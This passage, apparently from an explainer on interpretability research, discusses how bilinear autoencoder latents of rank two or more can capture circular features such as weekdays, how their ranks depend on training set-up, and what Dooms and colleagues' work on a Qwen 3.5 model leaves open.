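The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on are perpendicular, and the latent's rank is the number of terms with a nonzero weight. A latent of rank one responds to a single direction, regardless of sign. A circle needs rank two and a sphere rank three. With two equal weights, the latent has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so it can detect that a text mentions a weekday without indicating which one. The position in the plane gives the day.

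The statistical test relies on researchers to group ordinary latents correctly after training. A bilinear autoencoder could solve this practical problem because it learns the groups during training. Its ranks are also less sensitive to tiny changes in shape. For example, the circle and the thousand-sided polygon both need rank two, although Definition 2 classifies them differently.

A latent of rank two can still be reducible. It could contain the directions for poodle and greyhound just as it could contain a circle. Dooms and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 and often saw several non-perpendicular directions share one latent. S and M would still be useful for examining the points inside such a latent.

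The ranks also depend on the training set-up. When the autoencoder could combine only a few directions in each latent, about five dimensions captured most latents well. Without that limit, most latents used nearly all the available dimensions. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual latents agreed by 15 to 50 percent, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90 percent for similar penalties. A judgment about whether one particular plane is a single feature would depend on the individual latents, which are less stable than the subspaces.

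Quadratic latents don't yet answer the objection from use either. One can read their geometry from the autoencoder's weights without running any text through it, but those weights are not the language model's. Dooms and colleagues leave it to future work to remove such latents from a model's activations and see what changes.
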